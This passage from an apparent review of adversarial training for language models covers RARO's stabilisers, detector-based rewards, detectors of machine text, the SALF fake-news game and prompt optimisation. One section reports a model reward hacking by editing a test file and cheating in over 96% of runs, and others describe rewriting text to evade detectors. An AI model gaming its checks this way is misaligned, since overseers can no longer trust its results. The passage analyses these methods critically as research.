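| DeepMath | 7B | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry | 3B | 2.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
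| Poetry | 7B | 5.9 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

These margins are much larger than GAD's, and the maths results don't depend on a judge's taste. The researchers chose checkpoints on a validation set and kept the test set separate. On DeepMath, an exact checker was still better by 7 to 10 points, so the detector's verdicts are a useful but imperfect substitute for one. The poetry results call for more caution because they depend on GPT-5's preferences.

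The detector stays useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers in a knockout tournament raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Training against a detector still converges slowly. On Countdown, RARO needed more steps than training with an exact checker to reach similar accuracy, because the detector first had to learn what to look for. Each step also took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

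### How RARO fails without its stabilisers

The researchers removed each component in turn and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. The appendix describes what went wrong in three of the runs.

| Removed | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3% | Rewards stayed steady |
| Shared model for both roles | 39.4% | – |
| Tie option | 38.6% | – |
| Side-by-side comparison | 36.9% | The generator's reward became much noisier |
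| Detector's written reasoning | 35.9% | The detector always declared a tie |
| Replay | 35.4% | The detector's reward swung widely, then it always declared a tie |

The limited number of test questions alone gives each accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The drops in accuracy from removing replay or the detector's reasoning are therefore fairly convincing, but the drop from using two separate models could be due to chance.

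Without replay, RARO was no better than likelihood training, which scored 35.7%. This is the clearest evidence that forgetting can ruin adversarial training of a large language model. The swings began after about 300 steps, and the researchers say the generator cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the detector had forgotten. Replay made a much smaller difference in ColdGANs and in Ma and colleagues' experiment. RARO's store goes back to the start of the run, while Ma and colleagues' pool covered 16 steps, so longer memory may explain part of the difference. The tasks and detectors also differ greatly.

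The reward table explains why two of the broken runs ended in the same place. A detector that can't reason, or that has lost the ability to spot the generator's tricks, is right less than 55% of the time and earns more by always declaring a tie. The generator then gets 0.6 for everything, and its training stops. The detector also stops trying other verdicts, so training can't reinforce one that would earn a higher reward. Rewards also went flat in an early text GAN, but there the detector rejected everything instead of declaring ties.

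Training can work despite frequent ties. In the working version, about 70% of verdicts were ties after 150 steps. If the verdicts in a group of 16 were independent, all 16 would be ties only 0.3% of the time, so nearly every group would still contain some signal.

*Escaping the Verifier* concludes that RARO doesn't depend on a finely tuned setting, but the test behind this covers little ground:

| Setting | Values tried | Validation result |
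|---|---|---|
| Detector's tie reward, DeepMath | 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 | 41.1%, 42.0%, 40.7% |
| Generator's tie reward, DeepMath | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 40.8%, 40.2%, 42.0% |
| Weight on the generator's role, poetry | 4/5, 2/3, 1/3 | 64.0, 68.8, 66.2 (score out of 100) |

The three values tested for the detector's tie reward span less than a tenth of its possible range, 0 to 1. All three are above 0.5, the point below which a detector would have no reason to declare a tie. The generator's tie reward varied more widely in the test and seems to matter little. The test doesn't cover the learning rate, the share of replay, or the balance of the two roles on DeepMath. The researchers seem to have had to tune that balance, since the generator's role has a weight of 1/2 on Countdown, 1/3 on poetry and 1/9 on DeepMath.

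Poetry was also less stable than the other tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the generator's and detector's rewards oscillated, as did the validation score, although it trended upwards overall. The paper compares this to image GANs whose detectors overfit to temporary quirks of the generator. The tie reward may have contributed, because it was exactly 0.5 on poetry, so a detector that couldn't distinguish the expert's poem earned the same on average by guessing as by declaring a tie.

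### Adding an exact check

Many tasks have a check that captures only part of what people want. A bug fix can pass every test and still be a needless rewrite of the whole program. The method in *Right in the Right Way* therefore rewards text y with

reward = [y passes the check] · D(φ(y))

The bracket is 1 or 0, D is the detector's estimate of how likely it is that a person wrote the text, and φ selects the detector's input.

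Multiplying the two parts of the reward can favor honest work where adding them would favor cheating. Suppose a generator can cheat the check every time, with D = 0.05, or work honestly and pass 40% of the time, with D = 0.5. Adding the parts gives an average reward of 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 for cheating and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 for honest work, while multiplying them gives 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 for cheating and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for honest work. In the paper's experiments, the choice made little difference for bug fixing but a large difference on a puzzle task whose check the model could cheat.

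On that task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could earn reward by altering the test file instead of solving the problem. Reinforcement learning on the check alone led to cheating in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty towards a model trained on demonstrations. With the detector, cheating briefly rose around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, probably because cheating, once common, helped the detector identify generated text. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Because 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating, a generator that matched them perfectly would have cheated more than this one did. This generator had dropped a minority behaviour from its reference text, which in most settings would count as mild mode collapse.

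In the other tasks, the detector mainly preserved style. Bug-fixing accuracy rose from 50% to 65% with edits about as small as human ones, and the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Using the check or judge alone gave similar scores, but the bug fixes were wholesale rewrites and the stories were monotonous. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

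This paper is one of the few recent ones to measure variety directly. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each model on 15 features such as genre, pacing and tone, and the stories produced after training with the detector were more varied and closer to the human distribution. During training, the detector was given summaries of plot, style and tone, so the measure overlaps with what the training rewarded.

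The researchers gave the detector summaries because it relied heavily on length when it read whole stories. With whole stories, length also oscillated during training, and the reward from the judge was lower. Choosing what the detector reads can therefore prevent a shortcut, but the generator isn't trained to match anything the summary leaves out. The researchers report that engineering effort reduced the instability of adversarial training without eliminating it.

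*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* changes how the detector's training examples are labelled. A generated solution counts as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and an expert solution with deliberately inserted errors counts as bad, so the detector can't succeed by recognising the generator's style. On grade-school maths, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 56% accuracy with the agreement rule and 31% without it. But when a problem has a single right answer, agreement with the expert is close to an exact check, so the gain is weak evidence about how well adversarial training works by itself.

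The method warms up the detector for 250 steps, then updates it three times for each generator update, with replay covering the 50 most recent batches. The researchers tested only one of the method's stabilisers separately, the cap on token rewards. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% across different caps, and training with no cap also reached 58%. It is unknown how much replay and the extra detector updates contribute.

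In the same paper, more frequent rewards made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model less accurate on the maths problems. It reached 85.8% accuracy with a single score at the end of each solution, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4% with a score for every token, compared with 70.1% for likelihood training. Token scores did harm here, although SeqGAN generated hundreds of extra completions per text to obtain them, because this method averages them into one advantage for the whole text before the update. The finer scores therefore add more of the detector's mistakes without showing the generator which tokens were good. The paper reports that frequent rewards were generally more prone to collapse, although a score for every token worked well with some other models.

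### When the detector is the product

Detectors of machine-generated text often fail on text that someone has paraphrased or lightly edited. Adversarial co-training can help, with the generator serving only to improve the detector. RADAR (2023) used a paraphrasing model as the detector's opponent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced GREATER in *Iron Sharpens Iron*. Its adversary makes small changes to existing machine-written texts. At each step, the adversary is updated and alters a batch of texts, and the detector then trains on both the original and the altered versions.

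Li and colleagues compared the two methods on the same data, with an ordinary fine-tuned detector as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of attempts that fooled the detector, so lower is better. The third row averages five automated attacks from other papers.

| Test | No defence | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 70.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Average of 11 kinds of edited or rewritten text, including paraphrasing | 33.8 | 17.1 | 1.8 |
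| Average of five automated attacks | 60.1 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| GREATER's own adversary | 96.6 | 71.0 | 46.1 |
| Average of all tests | 45.2 | 18.6 | 5.5 |

RADAR did best on paraphrasing, the kind of change it had trained against. It was much weaker against other changes. Text with typing errors, for example, evaded it 41.5% of the time. GREATER's detector generalized better. It had trained only against its own adversary, yet the success rate of the five other attacks fell by about nine tenths. Some of those attacks replace individual words, as GREATER's adversary does, so they were not entirely new to the detector. But paraphrasing is a different kind of change, and its success rate fell from 70.6% to 3.5%.

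The paper's abstract reports an improvement of only 0.67 percentage points over the best earlier defence. That figure compares GREATER's average over all tests with the average of an earlier method, OUTFOX, on edited text alone. On edited text, GREATER averaged 1.8% and OUTFOX 6.2%.

GREATER's own adversary still succeeded 46.1% of the time against the finished detector, so an opponent who adapts to the detector is likely to succeed far more often than tests on a fixed list of known attacks would indicate. GREATER also reduced the success rate of paraphrasing with each of seven other pretrained models as the detector, but the resulting rate ranged from 1.7% to 43.4% depending on the model.

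The success rates also count only how often machine-written texts pass as human. A detector that labelled every text as machine-written would reduce them to zero, so they are meaningful only alongside the rate of false alarms on human writing.

Li and colleagues assess the adversary by its success, its efficiency, and the fluency and faithfulness of the altered texts, but they don't measure how varied its changes are. An adversary that always made the same kind of change could leave a detector with only a narrow defence, which is roughly the pattern in RADAR's results. GREATER's good performance on unfamiliar attacks is indirect evidence that its adversary was varied enough. The adversary also starts from existing texts, so it can't collapse onto a few outputs as a generator writing from nothing can. ARAML gained stability from a similar restriction when it trained on altered real sentences.

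### Where the old failures went

Total collapse has become rare. GAD, RARO and the method that adds an exact check all improve on likelihood training, and none is reported to end in the repeated tokens that ruined Wong's experiment. Pretraining is probably a large part of the reason, since a generator that starts out fluent and has a small learning rate would have to degrade a great deal before it collapsed. But RARO still lost its whole advantage when one stabiliser was removed.

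Partial collapse is harder to rule out, because most of these papers report only quality. Chi and colleagues found a hint of it in a toy experiment, where a student restricted to a single bell curve had to imitate a teacher with several peaks. Likelihood training spread the student over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on those it could reach. They regard this as an advantage for distillation, and it may well be one for a small model that can't copy everything its teacher does, but the same tendency also leads to less varied output.

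Wu and colleagues trained a single model to both write and judge maths problems, and they report no mode collapse. However, 28% of the trained model's problems began with a bakery. The team points out that the problems diverge after the opening and that the model showed a similar tendency before training. Whether 28% is too many depends on how often real problems in the dataset begin that way.

A saturated detector now hinders training mainly by scoring generated texts too similarly, rather than by scoring them all low. After one round of training, Wu and colleagues' detector gave real problems an average score above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2. Scores that low would have left the generator in an early text GAN with too little reward to learn from. Wu and colleagues' generator kept improving because they standardised the scores within each batch, and some generated problems still scored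 higher than others. GRPO is vulnerable when the scores within a group are too close together to rank the responses reliably, or identical because the detector always declares a tie.

The settings that matter most have also changed. The recent methods use similar small learning rates, around one to five millionths for the generator, and none relies on finding a rate so low that adversarial training has no effect. The decisive choices are now about the design of the game: which model to warm up, how much reward to give for a tie, how far back replay should reach, and what the detector receives as input. These are harder to sweep through than learning rates because several of them, such as the content of a summary, have no numerical scale.

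## Adversarial training by rewriting prompts

All the methods so far train the generator by changing its weights. Users can't do this with a model that returns only text, but they can still change its prompt. Prompt-level optimisation therefore updates each player's prompt instead of its weights.

### Prompts in place of weights

*Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhou, Ou and colleagues, 2024) developed the analogy that the later work on fake news uses. Its method, agent symbolic learning, improves a language agent without an adversary. A language agent here is a chain of model calls, each with its own prompt and tools.

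| Neural network | Agent symbolic learning |
|---|---|
| Layer | One step in the chain |
| Weights | Prompts, tools and the order of the steps |
| Loss | A written assessment of the result, with a score |
| Gradient | A written criticism of each step |
| Weight update | A rewrite of the prompts, tools or chain |
| Learning rate | An instruction on how boldly to rewrite |

The agent first runs on a training example and stores the input and output of every step. A language model reads this record and writes the loss, with or without access to the correct answer. It then criticises each step from last to first, taking into account its criticism of the step after. If an essay rambles because the plan was vague, the criticism can pass from the writing step back to the planning step. Further language model calls then rewrite the agent. *STEVE* (2026) describes much the same loop, with one model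 to carry out the task, one to criticise and one to rewrite.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison with gradients. A rewrite can easily make results worse, so Zhou and colleagues run the example again after each update and restore the old agent if the score has dropped. The score also comes from a language model, so this safeguard is only as reliable as that model's judgement.

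On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method raised accuracy from 23.8% to 38.8% with GPT-3.5 and from 56.0% to 60.7% with GPT-4. On five small programming projects, the average score rose from 2.4 to 3.8 out of 4. On a coding test with GPT-3.5, the method scored 64.5%, while DSPy, which searches over combinations of prompt parts, scored 66.7%, although Zhou and colleagues say that their method consistently beats the alternatives. Simple initial agents generally worked best, and elaborate ones tended to make performance unstable.

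### Adversarial in-context learning

The earlier *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Do, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) turns prompt optimisation into a two-player game between a generator and a detector. Each player's prompt contains an instruction and a few worked examples. The generator answers a question, and the detector classifies an answer as "real" or "generated". The detector's probability for "real" serves as D in the original GAN objective.

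A third model then proposes five rewordings of one part of a prompt, without any information about what went wrong. The method recalculates the objective with each rewording and adopts the best one only if it improves on the current prompt. It does this for the detector's instruction and examples, then for the generator's. This process is closer to trial and error than to gradient descent.

That test covers real answers as well as generated ones. Suppose the detector gives a real answer 0.8 and a generated one 0.4, so the objective is log 0.8 + log 0.6 = −0.73. If a rewording lowered both scores, to 0.5 and 0.1, the detector would reject the generated answer more firmly, but the objective would fall to −0.80 and the method would discard the change. If a rewording lowered only the generated answer's score, to 0.3, the objective would rise to −0.58 and the method would keep the change.

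Do and colleagues used three rounds with five examples each. Their method beat the other prompt optimisers they tried on all the tasks in their main comparison. A selection:

| Test | Model | Original prompt | Best other optimiser | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, GSM8K | ChatGPT | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| School maths, GSM8K | Vicuna-13B | 40.7 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | ChatGPT | 71.0 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
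| Describing data in words, WebNLG | Vicuna-13B | 52.5 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Resolving pronouns, WSC | text-davinci-002 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 73.8 |

When they removed the detector and let the third model keep rewriting, ChatGPT's maths score fell to 71.6, well below its score with the original prompt. This shows that the rewritten prompts need to be filtered, but not that the filter has to be an adversary. The WebNLG results are better evidence for the adversary. The final test there was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. Choosing ChatGPT's rewordings by ROUGE-L on a small validation set gave a score of 60.7, while choosing them by the adversarial objective gave 63.6.

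More training didn't help. With ChatGPT and five examples per round, maths accuracy on a validation set of 80 problems fell from 82.5% after three rounds to 77.5% after five. The difference is only four problems, but results also got worse in most of the other comparisons with five examples per round. Do and colleagues suspect overfitting.

They also conclude that a detector stronger than the generator can do harm, but their worst results come from runs that also used a weaker generator. With Vicuna-13B as the generator throughout, the maths score rose from 41.9 with a weaker detector to 43.9 with an equal one and 44.2 with a stronger one, while the WebNLG score fell from 61.1 to 59.3 and 58.8. The balance between the generator and detector may matter here, but these runs don't establish whether a stronger detector helps or hurts.

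### LLM-GAN

*LLM-GAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the numerical objective with written explanations. GPT-3.5-turbo serves as both generator and detector, and each role has a written list of strategies that starts out empty. The generator turns a real news item into a fake one and explains what is fake about it. The detector gives a verdict and its reasons. If the detector catches the fake, the generator revises its strategies using the detector's reasons. Otherwise, the detector revises its own strategies using the generator's explanation.

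In a second stage, the detector classifies labelled real and fake news. Another model call explains the detector's mistakes, and the detector revises its strategies again.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on Weibo21, a set of Chinese social media posts, and GossipCop, a set of English celebrity stories. The table lists separate F1 scores for real and fake items. ARG, the strongest earlier method they tested, combines a small trained classifier with guidance from a language model.

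| Detector | Weibo21, real | Weibo21, fake | GossipCop, real | GossipCop, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo with an ordinary prompt | 0.774 | 0.676 | 0.884 | 0.519 |
| ARG | 0.804 | 0.764 | 0.926 | 0.653 |
| LLM-GAN | 0.812 | 0.796 | 0.934 | 0.712 |

Both kinds of score rose, so the detector became better at telling real items from fake ones rather than just calling more items fake. On Weibo21, the average of the two F1 scores was 0.725 with the ordinary prompt, 0.760 without the second stage, and 0.804 with the full method, so the adversarial stage seems to account for about half of the gain.

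Wang and colleagues did not compare this with practice against a generator whose strategies never change, so some of the benefit may come just from seeing fake examples. They also did not evaluate the generator.

### How SALF works

Tian and colleagues combined the two ideas, using written losses and gradients inside an adversarial game. They call the result SALF, for Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework. Each run starts from an existing fake news item and repeats five steps:

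1. The generator rewrites the latest version of the item, keeping its meaning.
2. Six debaters discuss the new version. Three argue that it is true and three that it is fake, in opening statements, questions and rebuttals, and closing statements.
3. A judge, also a language model, reads the transcript and decides which side was more convincing.
4. If the judge calls the item true, the detector updates. A model call extracts the strategy from the generator's prompt and adds it to the prompts of the three debaters who argue "fake".
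5. The generator updates whatever the verdict. One call turns the item and the debate into a written loss, a second turns the loss into suggestions, and a third rewrites the generator's prompt.

GPT-4o mini ran the debates and the optimisation, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the news. A round used about 4,000 tokens per item, roughly 85% of them in the debate.

SALF's algorithm adopts every rewrite and returns the latest prompt as the "refined" one. The earlier methods have safeguards that SALF lacks. Adversarial in-context learning discards a rewording that doesn't improve the objective, and agent symbolic learning rolls back an update that lowers the score.

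A GAN's detector receives only texts, whereas SALF's detector also receives the generator's strategy after each miss. Someone who spreads fake news would not reveal their strategy, so the detector's progress in the game may overstate what it could learn from texts alone.

The public code may not update the detector. The documentation of the code repository, *SALF* by RefrainTC, lists the detector update in its workflow, but it also says that the current implementation keeps the detector's prompts fixed, and it suggests an update mechanism as an extension. Without detector updates, the loop is ordinary prompt optimisation against a fixed detector.

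### What the rewards favour

SALF defines a reward for each player:

Reward_D = 1 − E[evasion]

Reward_G = α · E[evasion] + (1 − α) · E[similarity]

Here E is an average over the items the generator writes. Evasion is 1 if the judge calls the item true and 0 otherwise. Similarity is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the item keeps the original's meaning, and α is 0.5. The rewards are used only to decide when to stop rewriting. The run ends when neither reward has improved by more than a threshold such as 0.05, or after a preset number of rounds.

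Because the loop includes no real news, a detector that calls everything fake has an evasion rate of zero and gets the maximum reward of 1 against any generator. The generator's best response is to leave the original item unchanged, which gives a similarity of 1 and a reward of 0.5. Neither player can then do better by changing alone, so this useless pair meets Tian and colleagues' definition of an equilibrium. The original GAN objective rules it out because its first term penalises low scores on real texts, and adversarial in-context learning keeps that term.

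SALF doesn't maximise the detector's reward directly, so it need not reach the same result. But nothing in the training loop counteracts that result, because only the debaters who argue "fake" get new material.

### The generator against outside detectors

Tian and colleagues tested the generator on five detectors that did not adapt to it. ENDEF is a small trained classifier, and ARG-D is a version of ARG that needs no language model calls. The table gives F1 on fake items before and after one round of rewriting.

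| Detector | Weibo21, before | Weibo21, after | GossipCop, before | GossipCop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 | 0.186 | 0.452 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.723 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.119 |
| ENDEF | 0.711 | 0.495 | 0.611 | 0.587 |
| ARG | 0.764 | 0.552 | 0.656 | 0.565 |
| ARG-D | 0.745 | 0.360 | 0.619 | 0.501 |

The average relative falls are 53.4% on Weibo21 and 34.2% on GossipCop. The two general-purpose language models did worst, and Tian and colleagues conclude that such models are more vulnerable than traditional detectors. Another possible explanation is that both models were also part of the adversarial loop. MBZUAI's *Improving through argument* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, points out that DeepSeek V3 both wrote and judged the items in the case with the largest fall. GPT-4o mini served as debater and optimiser, so the experiment includes no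 general-purpose model independent of the generator.

A more basic problem is that there is no plain rewrite for comparison. Asking DeepSeek V3 to polish each item once, with no debate or feedback, might also have lowered the scores. Without that control, the table shows that the rewritten items are harder to detect, but not how much the adversarial game contributed. *RADAR* (2026), a later fake-news method (not the 2023 defence against paraphrasing), includes controls of this kind. It trains model weights but still uses written feedback, and it compares its detector with detectors trained on the same amount of fake news from a generator that never adapts.

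Tian and colleagues also tested a second round for ARG. F1 and accuracy together determine how many fake items ARG caught. On GossipCop after one round, accuracy was 0.796, so the error rate was 0.204. F1 equals 2c/(2c + error rate), where c is the share of all items that are fakes ARG caught, so an F1 of 0.565 gives c = 0.132. Wang and colleagues list 234 fakes among the 1,258 items in the standard test set, or 18.6%. Assuming Tian and colleagues used that set, ARG caught 71% of the fakes. The other percentages below come from the same calculation and also assume the standard test sets.

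| ARG's performance | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo21: F1 on fake items | 0.764 | 0.552 | 0.516 |
| Weibo21: fake items caught | 83% | 51% | 47% |
| Weibo21: real items called fake | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| GossipCop: F1 on fake items | 0.656 | 0.565 | 0.504 |
| GossipCop: fake items caught | 62% | 71% | 61% |
| GossipCop: real items called fake | 6% | 19% | 19% |

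The Weibo21 results are as expected. ARG misses many more fakes, and its errors on real news, which SALF doesn't rewrite, stay the same. On GossipCop, F1 fell in the first round because ARG wrongly flagged three times as many real items, even though it caught more of the rewritten fakes than of the originals. Tian and colleagues attribute the lower scores on real news to fakes that passed as true, but that can't explain this fall, since fewer fakes passed. Something besides the rewriting probably changed between the two tests, perhaps the decision threshold or the sample. The other four detectors show no such jump in false alarms. From the first round to the second, ARG's false alarms stayed level and the share of fakes it caught fell by 10 points, so the second fall is better evidence of the generator's effect than the first.

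People were also fooled more often. On Weibo21, evaluators' F1 on fake items fell from 0.708 to 0.507. The reported fall on GossipCop is larger, from 0.615 to 0.214, but the scores for the original items are inconsistent. They imply an F1 of 0.789 on real items, yet the reported accuracy is 0.812, and accuracy can't be higher than both F1 scores.

### The refined debate detector

The other half of the claim is that the detector improves as well. Tian and colleagues compared the original debate detector with the version after one update, on news from the first round:

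| Dataset | Detector | Fake items caught | F1 on fake items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo21 | Original | 16.5% | 0.283 |
| Weibo21 | Refined | 21.7% | 0.356 |
| GossipCop | Original | 44.9% | 0.619 |
| GossipCop | Refined | 53.4% | 0.696 |

The F1 gains are 7.3 and 7.7 points. All the test items were fake, so accuracy and recall are identical in the published results. False alarms were also impossible, so F1 depends only on the share of fakes caught, r, and equals 2r/(1 + r). As with GREATER's success rates, a detector that called everything fake would get a perfect score. One that guessed at random, with even odds, would have an F1 of 0.667, which is better than both versions on Weibo21 and the original on GossipCop.

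A detector that merely labeled items "fake" slightly more often would therefore show the same improvement. On Weibo21, randomly switching one in 16 of the original detector's "true" labels to "fake" would be enough. Such a shift is quite likely because the update strengthens only one side of the debate. Testing the same two detectors on real news would determine whether the shift explains the improvement, and LLM-GAN's results show that such a test is easy to report.

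The test may also reuse the items that prompted the update. In the algorithm, the refined prompt is written after the detector misses a first-round item, and the test uses first-round items. If each item has its own debate prompts, as the algorithm suggests, the detector would get a second try at exactly the items it had missed, with a description of the strategy behind them. Some verdicts would change on a second try even with the original prompt, because the judge's decisions vary.

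Even on the most favourable reading, the refined detector still missed 78% of the rewritten items on Weibo21.

### Convergence after two rounds

Tian and colleagues conclude that SALF is close to convergence after two rounds. Their evidence is the generator's reward on GossipCop:

| Round | Evasion | Similarity | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5513 | 0.8963 | 0.7238 |
| 2 | 0.5938 | 0.8845 | 0.7392 |

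The reward rose by 0.0154, below the threshold of 0.05. But evasion counts for only half of the reward, so if similarity stayed the same, evasion would have to rise by more than 10 percentage points in a round to count as progress. The ARG scores on the same dataset also don't suggest that the generator could not improve further. F1 on fake items fell by 0.091 in the first round and 0.061 in the second. The case for diminishing returns is much stronger on Weibo21, where F1 fell by 0.212 and then 0.036.

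The comparison between rounds also depends on which detector the generator faced. The first-round evasion rate of 0.5513 matches the miss rate of the original detector, which caught 44.9% of items. The refined detector missed 46.6% of the same items, and against it the generator's first-round reward would have been about 0.681. If the second-round figure was measured against the refined detector, the generator's reward rose by about 0.058, which is above the threshold. If it was measured against the original detector, the comparison leaves out the detector's update and is weak evidence of whether the game had settled.

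The stopping rule requires the detector's reward to level off too. The detector's first update raised that reward by 0.085 on GossipCop, also above the threshold, and Tian and colleagues don't report a second-round value. Two rounds are in any case too few to distinguish convergence from slow progress or the start of a cycle, and Tian and colleagues warn that SALF may converge slowly.

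## Whether prompt-level training avoids the known failures

Tian and colleagues write that adversarial training of this kind can be sensitive to its settings and may run into mode collapse or slow convergence, but that SALF's symbolic approach is "designed to alleviate some of these numerical complexities". This is a cautious claim, and their main experiments don't test it. They measure how well the rewritten news evades detectors and keeps its meaning, but not how varied it is, and they don't compare SALF with a generator trained by updating its weights. Most of the relevant evidence comes from work on prompt optimisation without an adversary.

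Part of the claim needs no experiment, because fixed weights make some failures impossible:

| Failure | What fixed weights rule out | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or vanishing gradients | No gradient exists, so none has to pass through a token | The written criticism can be wrong or beside the point |
| Slow convergence | Scores near zero can't shrink the update | Rewrites can stop helping after a few rounds |
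| Mode collapse | Training can't damage the model itself | A prompt can confine the model to a few kinds of text |
| Cycling and forgetting | The weights can't lose an old skill | A rewrite can delete an old lesson, and the players can still chase each other |
| Sensitivity to settings | Nobody has to choose a numerical learning rate | Results can depend on the models, the wording, the judge and the number of rounds |

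### Written criticism is not a gradient

Early text GANs stalled when the detector scored every text near zero, which gave the generator almost nothing to learn from. Written criticism avoids this problem because it can still identify a different fault in each rejected text. SALF rewrites the generator's prompt whatever the verdict, so constant rejection doesn't stop the training.

The rewrites may not improve the prompt, however. Melcer and colleagues tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by optimising prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with invented operations. In the gradient-like method, one model call criticises the answers, a second turns this into criticism of the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt. A standard run made ten updates, each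 based on three questions. In "naive" runs, every rewrite replaced the old prompt, while in "validated" runs, the best of three rewrites replaced it only if it did better on 50 separate questions.

They then removed or corrupted parts that a real gradient method needs:

| Change | Expected effect if criticism acted like a gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One call rewrites the prompt directly | Worse prompts | Significantly worse in one of six comparisons |
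| The critic sees wrong answers labelled as correct | Much worse prompts | No significant drop in 12 comparisons |
| The critic sees no correct answers | Much worse prompts | Significantly worse in two of 12 comparisons, both on Web of Lies |
| Ten passes over the same 30 questions | Overfitting | Training accuracy about the same as after one pass |
| Ten passes with the same wrong answers each time | The model learns the wrong answers | It didn't learn them |

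The null results from the naive runs deserve more weight than those from the validated runs. The test for wrong answers had a 79% chance of detecting a large drop with 30 naive runs per version, but only a 12% chance with five validated runs per version.

Melcer and colleagues think the rewrites mostly add general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer within the length limit, and rarely anything specific to a question. This would explain why wrong answers did so little harm. It also means a rewrite can change the prompt as much when the criticism is wrong as when it is right.

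The same researchers ran a version built like a GAN. A critic with its own prompt judged the generator's answers, and its judgements guided rewrites of the generator's prompt. A second process rewrote the critic's prompt based on how well its judgements matched the true answers. This version was compared 24 times with using the true answers directly. Only one comparison showed a significant difference, and in that one the version with the critic did worse. Over ten updates, adding a trained critic did not reliably help, but it also caused no obvious breakdown.

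One of the best prompts from these runs came from a false criticism. According to the criticism, all three people in a puzzle told the truth, but it was impossible to tell whether one of them was lying. The next rewrite of the prompt added the false instruction that such puzzles always have definite answers. This raised test accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often, and "unknown" is seldom correct. In effect this was a mild mode collapse, since the generator stopped giving an answer that is occasionally correct.

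A follow-up on Web of Lies suggests that these methods work more like a search than gradient descent. Choosing the best of five rewrites was significantly better than adopting every rewrite, but testing a single rewrite before adopting it was not. Most of the benefit seems to come from having several chances to find a good prompt.

### Fewer rollouts, against a fixed scorer

The strongest evidence that prompt rewriting is fast comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which compares its method with GRPO on the same model, Qwen3 8B. The method runs a prompt on a few examples and gives a language model the full record, including any error messages from the evaluation. That model then writes a revised prompt. If the revision beats the old prompt on those examples, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

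GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on every task, a rollout here being one run of the system plus its evaluation. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against sources (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
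| Delegating work without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition maths (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Maths (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored 5.9 points higher on average and used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer counts only the 678 rollouts before the best IFBench prompt appeared, when no one could yet know that the search would find nothing better. Most of GEPA's rollouts were spent comparing candidate prompts on the validation set, and only 79 to 737 were on training examples.

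The largest gains came on tasks where a good instruction can explain something the model would otherwise miss. On HotpotQA, for example, GEPA's prompt for a second search instructed the model to look for documents the first search had not found. GRPO did clearly better on AIME, perhaps because instructions help less when the task is clear but the problems are too hard for the model.

Later results are mixed. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, largely through a prompt that told the model to output only the final answer. The paper cautions that this was a single optimisation run, which doesn't show how much results would vary between runs. *p1* (2026) found that GEPA hardly improved on the base model when the training problems were a mixture of hard reasoning tasks,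 and it describes GEPA's prompts as memorising. Melcer and colleagues found no overfitting in their runs, so it remains unclear whether rewritten prompts overfit.

None of these experiments has an adversary, so their speed may not fully carry over to training against a detector. GEPA decides which prompts to keep by comparing stored scores. If the detector changed after every round, old scores would not be comparable with new ones, and the detector would have to rescore the stored outputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also distinguishes adapting to a fixed evaluator from adapting to one that changes in response, and warns that a defence that works in one case may fail in the other.

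An early plateau, like SALF's after two rounds, is also hard to interpret, because the method may have converged quickly or the rewriter may have run out of useful things to add. Melcer and colleagues favour something like the second explanation for their own runs. They note that current models write a fairly complex prompt at the first step, whereas earlier work with older models found gains over many steps.

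### Narrow output from fixed weights

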